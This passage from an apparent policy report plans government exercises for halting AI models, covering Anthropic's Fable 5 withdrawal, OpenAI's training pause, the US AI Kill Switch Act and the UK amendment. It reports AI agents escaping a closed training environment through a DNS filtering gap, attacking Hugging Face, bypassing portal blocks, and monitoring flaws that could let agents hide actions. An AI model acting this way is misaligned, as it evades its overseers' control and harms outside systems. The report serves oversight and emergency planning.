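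There is little evidence that customers were harmed. The National Law Review warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their systems "may experience service interruption", but that was a forecast. The models had been on sale for only three days, too short for most hospitals or banks to have built anything important on them, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that organisations had used for a year, along with its predecessors, would probably do much more damage.

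The National Law Review's advice would still make a good inject. The publication warned that some software automatically moves to the latest model, and told companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. A hospital's IT desk might report that it does not use the halted model, unaware that its supplier's software had switched to it two days earlier. The exercise should record how long the hospital takes to find out.

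### The incident of 20 September

In OpenAI's September case, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web and no live internet. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. It got an answer to a test question about the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length from OpenAI's report.

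This did little harm, but the response was slow. The figures below combine Business Standard's account with Mediafax's Romanian report, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The 30-minute limit comes from the rules OpenAI published in August, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within that time that an alert is a false alarm.

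| Approximate time after the agent reached the chatbot | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Monitoring raises an alert |
| 18 minutes | A human reviewer starts looking at it |
| 48 minutes | The 30-minute limit passes |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff, confused about whether to stop it, took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, some of which its monitoring had rated less serious than expected. In some of them, the agent's failure to get the information it sought was treated as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had left the closed environment.

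Planners could use this almost as it happened. The simulation cell tells the developer's duty engineer that a run has triggered the automatic stop, and gives them a log showing that the run is still active. The engineer should check the log, notice the mismatch and stop the run by hand. Evaluators should also record who the engineer thinks has the authority to stop it.

### What OpenAI paused, and what it left running

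After stopping the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means running a model that can take actions, such as executing code or searching the web. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more testing.

It is unclear when OpenAI's pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI's report, as quoted by Business Standard, links the pause to the incident of 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI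 as resuming on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which points to 20 September. The company probably counted from the day it stopped the first run. If Condon's timing is right, other work on the most capable models continued for up to five days after the incident, and the full pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI's description of the restart mentions "internal inference", which suggests that customers kept their access to released products. The pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI made the decision itself, without a government order. Around the same time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In August, Forlini (2026) had reported an earlier pause, in which OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

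Four days before the September incident, OpenAI disclosed six other safety incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The public knew about the September incident within about a week, while Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach. But the cases differ, since the September incident happened inside OpenAI's own training environment, where the company was monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour.

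### Whether outsiders could check

Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the work had stopped. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, any customer could confirm it by sending a request and seeing it fail, but nobody outside OpenAI could run a similar check on a training run in a closed environment. Outsiders sometimes notice an active agent, as when the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Confirming that no agents are running is much harder and would require access to the company's own records.

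The restart was also hard to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. For those 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still in force. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

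A government that orders a stop to training would need something better, such as an inspector with access to the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. Exercise control can play that inspector and give players a schedule that lists one job on the halted model under an unfamiliar name.

### What the restart required

OpenAI's restart is the more useful of the two because the company described the work involved.

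1. It blocked the route. OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and limited DNS requests to an approved list.
2. It attacked its own system. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.
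3. It repaired what the tests found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.
4. It gave up on one model. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved, although its training already penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that the company planned to start a new run with extra alignment measures and tests.

The pause covered inference with tools, and the agents doing the testing in the second step needed tools, so OpenAI must have either used less capable models for the tests or exempted them from the pause. An order that bans all use of a model would also ban the tests meant to show that the model is safe to restart. The minister should therefore exempt the tests explicitly and restrict them to named machines.

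OpenAI reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the finding comes from the company that wanted to restart. A regulator could ask for a second team to repeat the tests before approving a restart, though that would take time.

Some of the safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitored. A developer would probably raise this if a minister made monitoring a condition of restart.

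During the tests OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in common web software, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February but had not released a new version. In an exercise, the AI developer could find a similar flaw on the second day and have to warn utilities already coping with the halt.

### The two cases side by side

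| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A report that users could bypass the safeguards | An agent that got past internet restrictions |
| Who decided | The government barred foreigners; Anthropic extended the block to everyone | OpenAI |
| Speed | About seven hours or less from the letter | About 2.5 hours from human review to stop one run; up to five days for the rest |
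| Scope | Two models, for all customers | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference on the most capable models |
| Notice to users | The same evening, with no lead time | A public announcement, but apparently no loss of service |
| Outside check | Customers could try the models | None at the time |
| Restart | The government lifted its order after 18 days | OpenAI restarted after its own tests and announced it 22 days later |

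The June halt was probably faster partly because it began with a letter that showed the company's lawyers what was prohibited. In September nobody outside OpenAI had told it to act, and its staff had to decide whether the alert was serious. So an official order may save time even when the company is willing to act, provided the order can be carried out as written. Exercise control could test this by giving the developer an order it cannot carry out exactly, such as one covering only foreigners. A good developer would call back within minutes to explain that it will have to switch off the model for everyone, and a good minister would have someone ready to reword the order.

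In neither case was the model doing harm through several operators when it was halted. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result, and OpenAI's agent was asking a chatbot for help with a search. No cloud company had to stop copies of an attacking model at the same time as its developer, and no chipmaker was involved. Both companies cooperated, so neither case shows what a government would do if a company refused.

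The times in the table are therefore a poor target for a halt during an attack. The Hugging Face attackers averaged 163 actions an hour, and at that rate they could take more than 1,100 further actions in seven hours. In a scripted attack, planners should give the developer and each cloud company a limit in minutes and record when the last one finishes, since the agents could keep acting until then.

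## Who could order a halt: the American bill and the British amendment

In June the Commerce Department halted two Anthropic models with a power meant for controlling exports, and in September OpenAI halted its own work without any order. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed powers designed for halting AI. The American bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or shut down a model. The British amendment would let a minister shut down data centres and AI systems. Neither was law in early September 2026, but both texts are detailed enough for planners to write a mock order from them.

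### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a 15-page bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and give the bill's powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Lieu's copy is stamped 13 July 2026, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so that attack did not prompt the draft. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the House record. Most bills never get past a committee, so planners should check this one's progress before they brief players on the law. They should also check the terms and progress of the AI Emergency Button Act, a separate proposal.

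The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The large developers should meet this test, as should a cloud company that resells enough of their models. A chipmaker or the owner of a data-centre building would not. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

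Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one. The text names no culprit, so an employee who blocked the instruction would count as well as an AI.
2. Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system hiding a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down.
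4. Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm, so officials would not have to wait for deaths. The drawback is that loss of control is defined very widely. An agent that ignored its instructions in any "high-stakes context" would qualify, and the one that bypassed blocks on the Australian Medicare portal to fetch spending statistics probably would too. The main protection against absurd orders is the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

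Covered companies would have a standing duty to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is slow compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about four and a half days.

The bill also describes a graduated order, but CISA would only have to consider it when writing the rules. The steps are throttling, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving organisations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, 90 days after the deadline for the binding rule, so companies could have to build their switches before the standards are published.

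#### The emergency order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order may include any of the actions that companies must be able to perform. Because the wording is "may include", an order could also require other actions, such as stopping a training run, which the bill never mentions.

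The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary use this power only if an incident "has occurred". In June nobody had reported an incident involving Fable 5, so the Secretary could not have used it. The export-control directive reached further than the Act would.

The order is also addressed to one company, "the covered entity at issue". Halting a model that three cloud companies resell would probably take four orders.

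On receiving the order, the company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system ran), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights saves evidence and makes a restart possible, but someone then has to guard a copy of a model that the government considers dangerous. CISA must verify the confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. No outsider did anything like this during OpenAI's September pause. Verification would also be a lot of work for CISA after its staff cuts.

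A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary, who also made the original decision, then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order could therefore run for a week before the company has exhausted that route. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The text doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so a good company lawyer would file in both places on the first day.

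The maximum fine is $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million for other violations. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day. If a shutdown would cost it half of that, defying the order would be cheaper than complying, at least until the government won a court order. CISA must also give notice and a hearing before it fines anyone, so a fine could not affect what happens on the first night. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days. A company whose off switch failed during an attack could try to use that clause.

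### The July intrusion under the bill

OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which is enough to count as loss of control. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked, but the Secretary would not have to settle this, because the goal was unintended under either explanation. The difficulties are in other parts of the definitions.

All four kinds of incident exclude events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which plainly did not include Hugging Face's servers, but it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were still being tested after they escaped. The government has the better argument, since otherwise a company could avoid the law by calling everything an evaluation. But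 its lawyers would have to make that argument in the middle of the night. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion when a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the research model behind much of the attack, which OpenAI never offered to anyone. On a narrow reading, the bill covers only systems that a company sells, so the Secretary would have power only over GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the weaker case against it. On a wider reading, OpenAI's products make it a covered company, and the bill then covers every sufficiently expensive system it operates. The wider reading fits the text better, because the sales test is part of the definition of a company, not of a system. Even on that reading, the bill would not cover a developer that has built a powerful model but sells nothing.

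The revenue test has a similar problem. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If officials had to count revenue separately for each model, a company that replaces its models every few months might never qualify. The Secretary could settle this by rule, and should do so before an emergency.

If the government had won all these arguments, an order on 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, could have fully halted the research model four days earlier. A CISA audit might also have found the version that OpenAI missed until 29 July. The 15-day report would have added little, because OpenAI went public within a day.

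The bill would have helped more in the Medicare case, if officials had accepted that the breach was a covered incident. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, so its report would have been due by 26 August, 15 days before it emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to the US government, and the bill does not require a company to tell the victim. It also exempts the report from freedom-of-information laws.

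### New clause 12

The British proposal would instead bring about a halt through data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had told a debate on 2 June 2026 that AI and data centres were one of two types of national emergency needing long-term planning, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's cyber regulations, is new clause 12 (NC12) in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

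NC12 would allow ministers to make regulations, which could then empower the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre. It would not itself give anyone that power. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network, such as that of an essential service, has been compromised, and that an AI system has caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously. They would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

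This threshold is far higher than the American one, and it covers criminals using an AI model as well as a model acting alone. The clause has no exclusion for tests, but it probably would not have covered the July intrusion either. It applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, which excludes an internal research model.

The regulations would have to require data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister, and hold "regular emergency exercises" to check that they can receive and implement a direction safely. After a shutdown, operators could not resume until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The American bill requires companies to be able to stop a model, but not to practise doing so.

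Within seven days of a direction, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. An operator could go to the High Court when ministers use their enforcement powers, which let them close premises or turn off systems themselves if they suspect an offence. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The clause does not mention a challenge to the original direction, so an operator who obeyed it would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The offence covers failing in the duties on equipment, channels, drills and restarting, but does not expressly cover disobeying a direction.

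### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 alongside more than a dozen other new clauses on 16 June, four days after the American directive on Fable 5. In her speech, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the model's withdrawal from foreign nationals as a reason to worry that a foreign decision could derail Britain's digital plans (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

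MPs do not seem to have voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, two of them on new clauses 13 and 14. Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) reports that the third was on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. Those pages give figures for two of the votes, both of which the government won by at least 84, so NC12 would have had little chance against government opposition.

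According to a written government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the bill does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope, but organisations that are in scope must manage the risks of any AI they use. When the bill reached the Lords, peers complained on 14 July of an "AI-shaped hole in it", according to Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*.

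Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then submitted a revised version of the clause with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, extends the duties from data-centre operators to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI on a substantial scale, which brings in the developers. The text also adds penalties of up to two years in prison.

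The British amendment has a drafting error that needs fixing. The peers inserted a subsection on penalties without updating the later cross-references, so the right to be told about the High Court now depends on ministers using powers under a subsection that contains only the penalties. It would be better for a lawyer to find this error in the exercise than during a real halt.

By early September peers had probably finished with the clause in Grand Committee, where a smaller group examines a bill line by line. The clause would follow Clause 29, and UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) already starts at Clause 37. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment the government opposes has to return at a later stage. Planners should check the report stage before assuming the clause has failed or survived.

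#### The government's alternative

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the government's minister in the Lords, has meanwhile tabled amendments that would create a different power, "vendor-related directions". A minister could direct an essential organisation to stop using, disable or remove goods or services from a supplier anywhere in the world if their use creates a risk to national security. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate.

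This would work as a halt on the customers' side. Ministers could tell hospitals and power companies to disconnect from a model, even one running in Virginia, without any action by the developer. That would address part of the problem, and it reaches further abroad than NC12. It would not stop a model that attacks those hospitals from outside, because the attacker is not one of their suppliers. Ministers would also need a list of who uses the model, and would have to send each organisation a direction that sets a reasonable time to comply. They must normally consult both the customer and the supplier, though national security can override this.

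Another of her amendments would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a minister in the Cabinet Office, use these powers as well as the Secretary of State. A script should give both ministers the same evidence to test whether they agree on who signs.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a law that could support a halt, though not a fast one. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model, and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. A provider that refuses a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine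 in the EU's Court of Justice. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these enforcement powers. Because they suit a dispute lasting weeks, the Commission's best role in an exercise covering a single night is to ask for information and find out which member states have already cut off the model on their own.

### The decisions, side by side

| Decision | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12, as revised in the Lords |
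|---|---|---|
| Who may order the halt? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting two other officials | The Secretary of State, once regulations confer the power |
| On what finding? | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise an essential network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Against whom? | A company that sells access to a very expensive model and earns at least $500 million from it | Data-centre operators, and providers of AI on a substantial scale |
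| What may the order contain? | Any proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | A shutdown |
| Who checks that it worked? | CISA | Nobody named |
| Who must hear the reasons? | Congress, with no deadline | Parliament, within seven days |
| How can the company object? | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days; the order stays in force | High Court, which can award compensation |
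| What ends the halt? | Not stated | An incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence |

The British amendment provides only for a shutdown, so a minister who wanted to throttle one model could only request it. The American bill would give officials the full range of measures, but it has no rule on how to bring a model back. The best mock order for an exercise would combine the American list of graduated measures with the British drills and restart conditions.

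The players will have to decide whether cyber defenders and the staff repairing the model may keep using it, and when the order expires, because neither text settles these questions. The American bill measures proportionality only against "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a Secretary could lawfully issue an order without asking how many hospitals would lose their software. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the emergency section does not repeat that requirement. Exercise control should make sure that a player raises the risk of disruption.

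### Objections to the power

Critics can reasonably fear that a government would use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes, help a competitor, or take away a service that its opponents rely on. The June directive gives this fear some force, because it came without specific reasons. The same official could not have issued it so easily under H.R. 9917, which requires a finding, consultation and a report to Congress. But those steps all happen within the executive branch or after the damage, and a week offline can be enough to lose customers to a rival.

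A short expiry date would be a better safeguard than a longer appeal. The order could lapse after 72 hours unless the Secretary renews it in writing, with the evidence attached, and a judge or a second cabinet member agrees. Officials facing a real emergency could easily meet that condition, because they would have much more evidence by the third day. The British duty to report within seven days has a similar effect, with no exception for secrecy. Ministers have been more guarded about their own directions under the bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that a minister answered "Yes" when asked whether Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions. A letter nine days after that debate made publication the default, subject to national security.

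A different objection is that an order would not work. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports a kill switch but told ITPro that it "only solves half the problem", because Britain depends on foreign technology that foreign governments can switch off. He sells a British alternative, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he is right that a British order would have limited reach. NC12 as first tabled covers British data centres, and even the Lords version would struggle to compel a provider with no staff or machines in the country. For a model hosted in the United States, a British minister would mostly have to ask American officials to act.

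That is a reason to rehearse the call, but a weak reason to do without the power. A partial stop still helps when attacking agents depend on a hosted model. In July, almost everything the agents did required OpenAI to keep answering their requests, so OpenAI alone could have stopped almost all of it. The objection is stronger when an agent has stolen passwords or moved to another model, because an order to the first developer would then need to be followed by other measures.

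Open-weight models are the hardest case. H.R. 9917 applies to a company that hosts a model, so a developer that only publishes weights falls outside it, and a developer that does both could switch off only the copy it hosts. The bill tells the Secretary to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, but new definitions would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. NC12 does slightly better if somebody in a British data centre is offering the model to essential services or large numbers of people, because the minister could act against the data centre without having to find the model's developer. Nobody could use either text against thousands of people running copies at home.

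Supporters of the power can accept all this. The most expensive models are mostly hosted, and a government can act on those today. As open-weight models catch up, the power will gain less time, as it did in the second turn of RAND's FlowGPT exercise, but that doesn't justify leaving ministers with no way to stop hosted models during the years when those models pose most of the danger.

### A government without a statute

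Most governments have neither of these laws, so their exercises should start from what they can do now. Most likely, a minister would first call the developer, explain the evidence and ask it to throttle or withdraw the model. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without an order, although those pauses mostly affected its own research. A company would find it harder to withdraw a popular product, because it may owe its customers a service. Its lawyer will probably ask for the request in writing and ask whether the government will defend the company if customers sue. Planners should get an answer from the finance ministry beforehand. H.R. 9917 would not settle this question, because it contains no protection from such lawsuits.

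Governments could also use powers that lawmakers wrote for something else. The June directive shows that this approach is fast but clumsy. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. They lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week. That limit is better designed than any in H.R. 9917. But ministers would have to show that existing law was not enough and draft the regulations during the emergency, and nobody would have installed the equipment or tested the telephone line beforehand.

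Governments are also large customers. They can stop using a model and advise hospitals and utilities to do the same, and they can put shutdown terms in their contracts before a crisis. A cloud company that wants to keep a national health service as a client may agree to an annual drill even if no law requires it. Such contracts would not cover companies that don't sell to the government, including any developer that has never sold anything.

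In the exercise, the legal adviser should tell the minister which of these routes is available under current law and how long each would take. If the only option is to request a halt and then spend several days drafting, the adviser should say so in the first hour. Exercise control could then give the players H.R. 9917 or NC12, marked as if enacted, and have them repeat the decision. Legislators would learn more about the value of the power from the difference between the two decisions, in hours and in what the players were willing to order, than from either text.

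## What developers, cloud operators and chipmakers can each switch off

A minister who orders a halt needs a company that can carry it out, and for a widely sold model that means several companies. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and sells it both directly and through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft used to have an exclusive arrangement with OpenAI. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), OpenAI revised that arrangement so that other cloud companies could sell its models, and Astra reached Bedrock on 8 September. Chipmakers generally gave up control of the chips these services run on when they sold them.

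### The developer

OpenAI controls its direct customers' accounts, the machines that answer their requests, its training runs and the master copy of the weights.

OpenAI can withdraw Astra from direct customers just by setting its servers to reject any request that names it. That should take minutes once someone with authority has decided. The weights can stay loaded, so service could return just as quickly, but staff could keep using the model by another route. For a complete stop, engineers would also have to unload the model and end every internal job that uses it.

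Stopping a training run takes a little more care. A large run uses thousands of chips, and engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished weights. Stopping the run loses any work done since the last checkpoint, so the developer will probably ask for a few minutes to save first, and a minister can usually agree. If agents in that run are attacking someone, stopping it immediately is worth losing that work.

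Deleting a model's weights would be permanent, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve them. Restricting access to them is more sensible, for instance by requiring two people to approve any use. But OpenAI's restrictions may not apply on Amazon's machines. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the model as running on Bedrock's own inference engine, so Amazon presumably holds a working copy. That copy may be encrypted with a key that OpenAI can withdraw, but the announcement doesn't cover this. Planners should ask both companies, because the answer determines which one they would need to call to stop Astra on Bedrock.

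OpenAI's own traffic figures could also mislead it. Customers can set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to use Astra on Bedrock, and those who do might notice no change after OpenAI withdraws the model from its own service. Exercise control could have a journalist send the minister's press office a screenshot of Codex running Astra 20 minutes after the announced stop. A good player would ask which company's account the programmer is using.

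### The cloud operators

AWS's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* shows 23 routes by which customers' software can reach the model, each a combination of address, name and region. Amazon would have to close them all. One uses an address that works only in Oregon. The other 22 use a second kind of address, which accepts requests in 17 regions, from Canada to Sydney, under a "global" name, and in five of those regions also under a name that keeps the request within North America. Blocking the Oregon address would leave these 22 working.

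Amazon would also have to end the requests in progress, then unload the model wherever global routing can send a request. An evaluator with an ordinary account could try all 23 routes in a few minutes. If every request fails, customers have lost access, but confirming that the model is no longer loaded requires Amazon's records. Microsoft has its own addresses and access controls, so it would need its own list, and neither company can confirm that the other has shut the model down.

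The effect of a throttle is harder to judge. Bedrock limits the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, that a customer may use each minute. Each token Astra writes counts as ten, so a request that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 uses 5,000 + 500 × 10 = 10,000. At one such request per action, the Hugging Face attackers' 163 actions an hour would have needed about 27,000 tokens a minute, and any limit above that would not have slowed them. Their real use was probably much higher, since agents also read files and each other's messages between actions. Exercise control should calculate how many tokens a minute its scripted agents would use beforehand. Otherwise the players may order a throttle without anyone noticing that it has no effect.

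Ordinary contracts work too slowly for an emergency. Amazon promises on its page that Astra will not reach the end of its life before 8 September 2027, with a "legacy" period of at least six months. An emergency halt needs a separate clause stating who may request it, how Amazon verifies the caller and how long it has to comply. Both companies' lawyers should bring that clause to the exercise if it exists, and the exercise is a good reason to write one if it doesn't.

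The order could also take tools away from the staff carrying it out. Amazon announced in August that its security teams were using two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol set up for defensive work, to find and fix flaws. An order covering "all OpenAI models" would remove both. An order naming the dangerous model and its derivatives would be safer, though GPT-5.6 Sol would be a difficult case because it was one of the two models involved in July.

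#### Rented machines

When a customer rents bare machines, the cloud operator can close the account, cut the network, stop the machines or switch off the electricity, but it may not know which model the machines are running, as cloud customers learned in Cyber Storm IX. It can see how hard the chips are working and how much data is moving, but it can't tell from this whether the customer is running a rogue agent or designing a drug.

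The operator should cut the network first. That stops the machines from attacking anyone else and preserves their memory, which investigators would lose if the machines were turned off. Cutting the power makes sense only if someone still has a way in that the operator can't close. The tenant may be a smaller cloud company with hundreds of customers, so closing its account could take down a clinic or a school. If there is time, the operator should ask for the tenant's customer list before acting.

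### What a cloud failure shows about side effects

Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 gives a rough idea of what happens when shared machines stop. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, a fault in the automated system that manages network addresses left a widely used Amazon database in Northern Virginia without a working address. Other Amazon services that depended on the database also failed. Snapchat, Fortnite and several British banks were among the services that went down or slowed.

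By Amazon's account, engineers repaired the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15, partly because the system that starts new machines had a backlog it could not clear without help. Planners should expect a similar delay after a halt. If a minister lifts an order at noon, every customer's software may try to reconnect at once, and the service could still be unreliable in the evening.

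The 2025 failure is only a rough guide to the harm an ordered halt would do. Withdrawing one model should do far less harm, because databases and websites would keep running. Switching off a whole region could do more, because most machines that were already running in 2025 stayed up. An ordered halt could also come with an hour's warning, unlike an accident. Still, the failure is a good argument for ordering a company to stop a model rather than shut down a data centre, wherever the company can be trusted to do it. The British amendment covers both, and a minister using it in an emergency might choose to shut down the data centre because that sounds more certain.

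Planners could also script effects from more recent failures. In November 2026, a nationwide halt to flights, a global failure of Microsoft Outlook and slowdowns at banks came within days of each other. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that the agency had found no sign of malicious cyber activity behind the flight stoppage and that "people just care about the outcomes" (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). An exercise could include an unrelated failure of this kind on the same afternoon as the halt, so that players have to work out which disruption they caused.

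A halt may hit smaller customers hardest. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells security software, told ITPro that smaller firms are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while large firms can afford several. A halt exercise with input only from banks and hospital groups would probably underestimate the harm.

### Nvidia's case against a kill switch

A chipmaker could in principle build chips that it can disable remotely. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for large AI models, rejected the idea in August 2025. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers would find and use any built-in switch, and that one flaw could then disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and many other systems at once. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read encrypted messages.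 Researchers found serious flaws in its design, and the scheme reduced users' confidence.

This argument is strong against a secret switch in every chip but weaker against a disclosed switch in data-centre chips alone, which would spare the scanners and radar. Nvidia accepts optional software that the owner controls, like the feature that wipes a lost phone. But an owner who is willing to stop can already turn the chips off, so a built-in switch would add something only when the owner refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of the machines. Those are also the cases where a mistake or a stolen key would do the most damage. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing a switch too, since foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could disable.

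The dispute hardly matters for a 2027 or 2028 exercise because the chips already installed will have no such switch, so planners should not write one into the script.

### Fleet monitoring

Nvidia has since moved towards monitoring. In December 2025 it previewed software that lets customers monitor all their chips from one screen, and stressed that it was optional and could not change a chip's settings. The product, Fleet Intelligence, went on general release in 2026. According to its documentation, a small program on each machine reports power draw, temperature, workload and errors. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it can also check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

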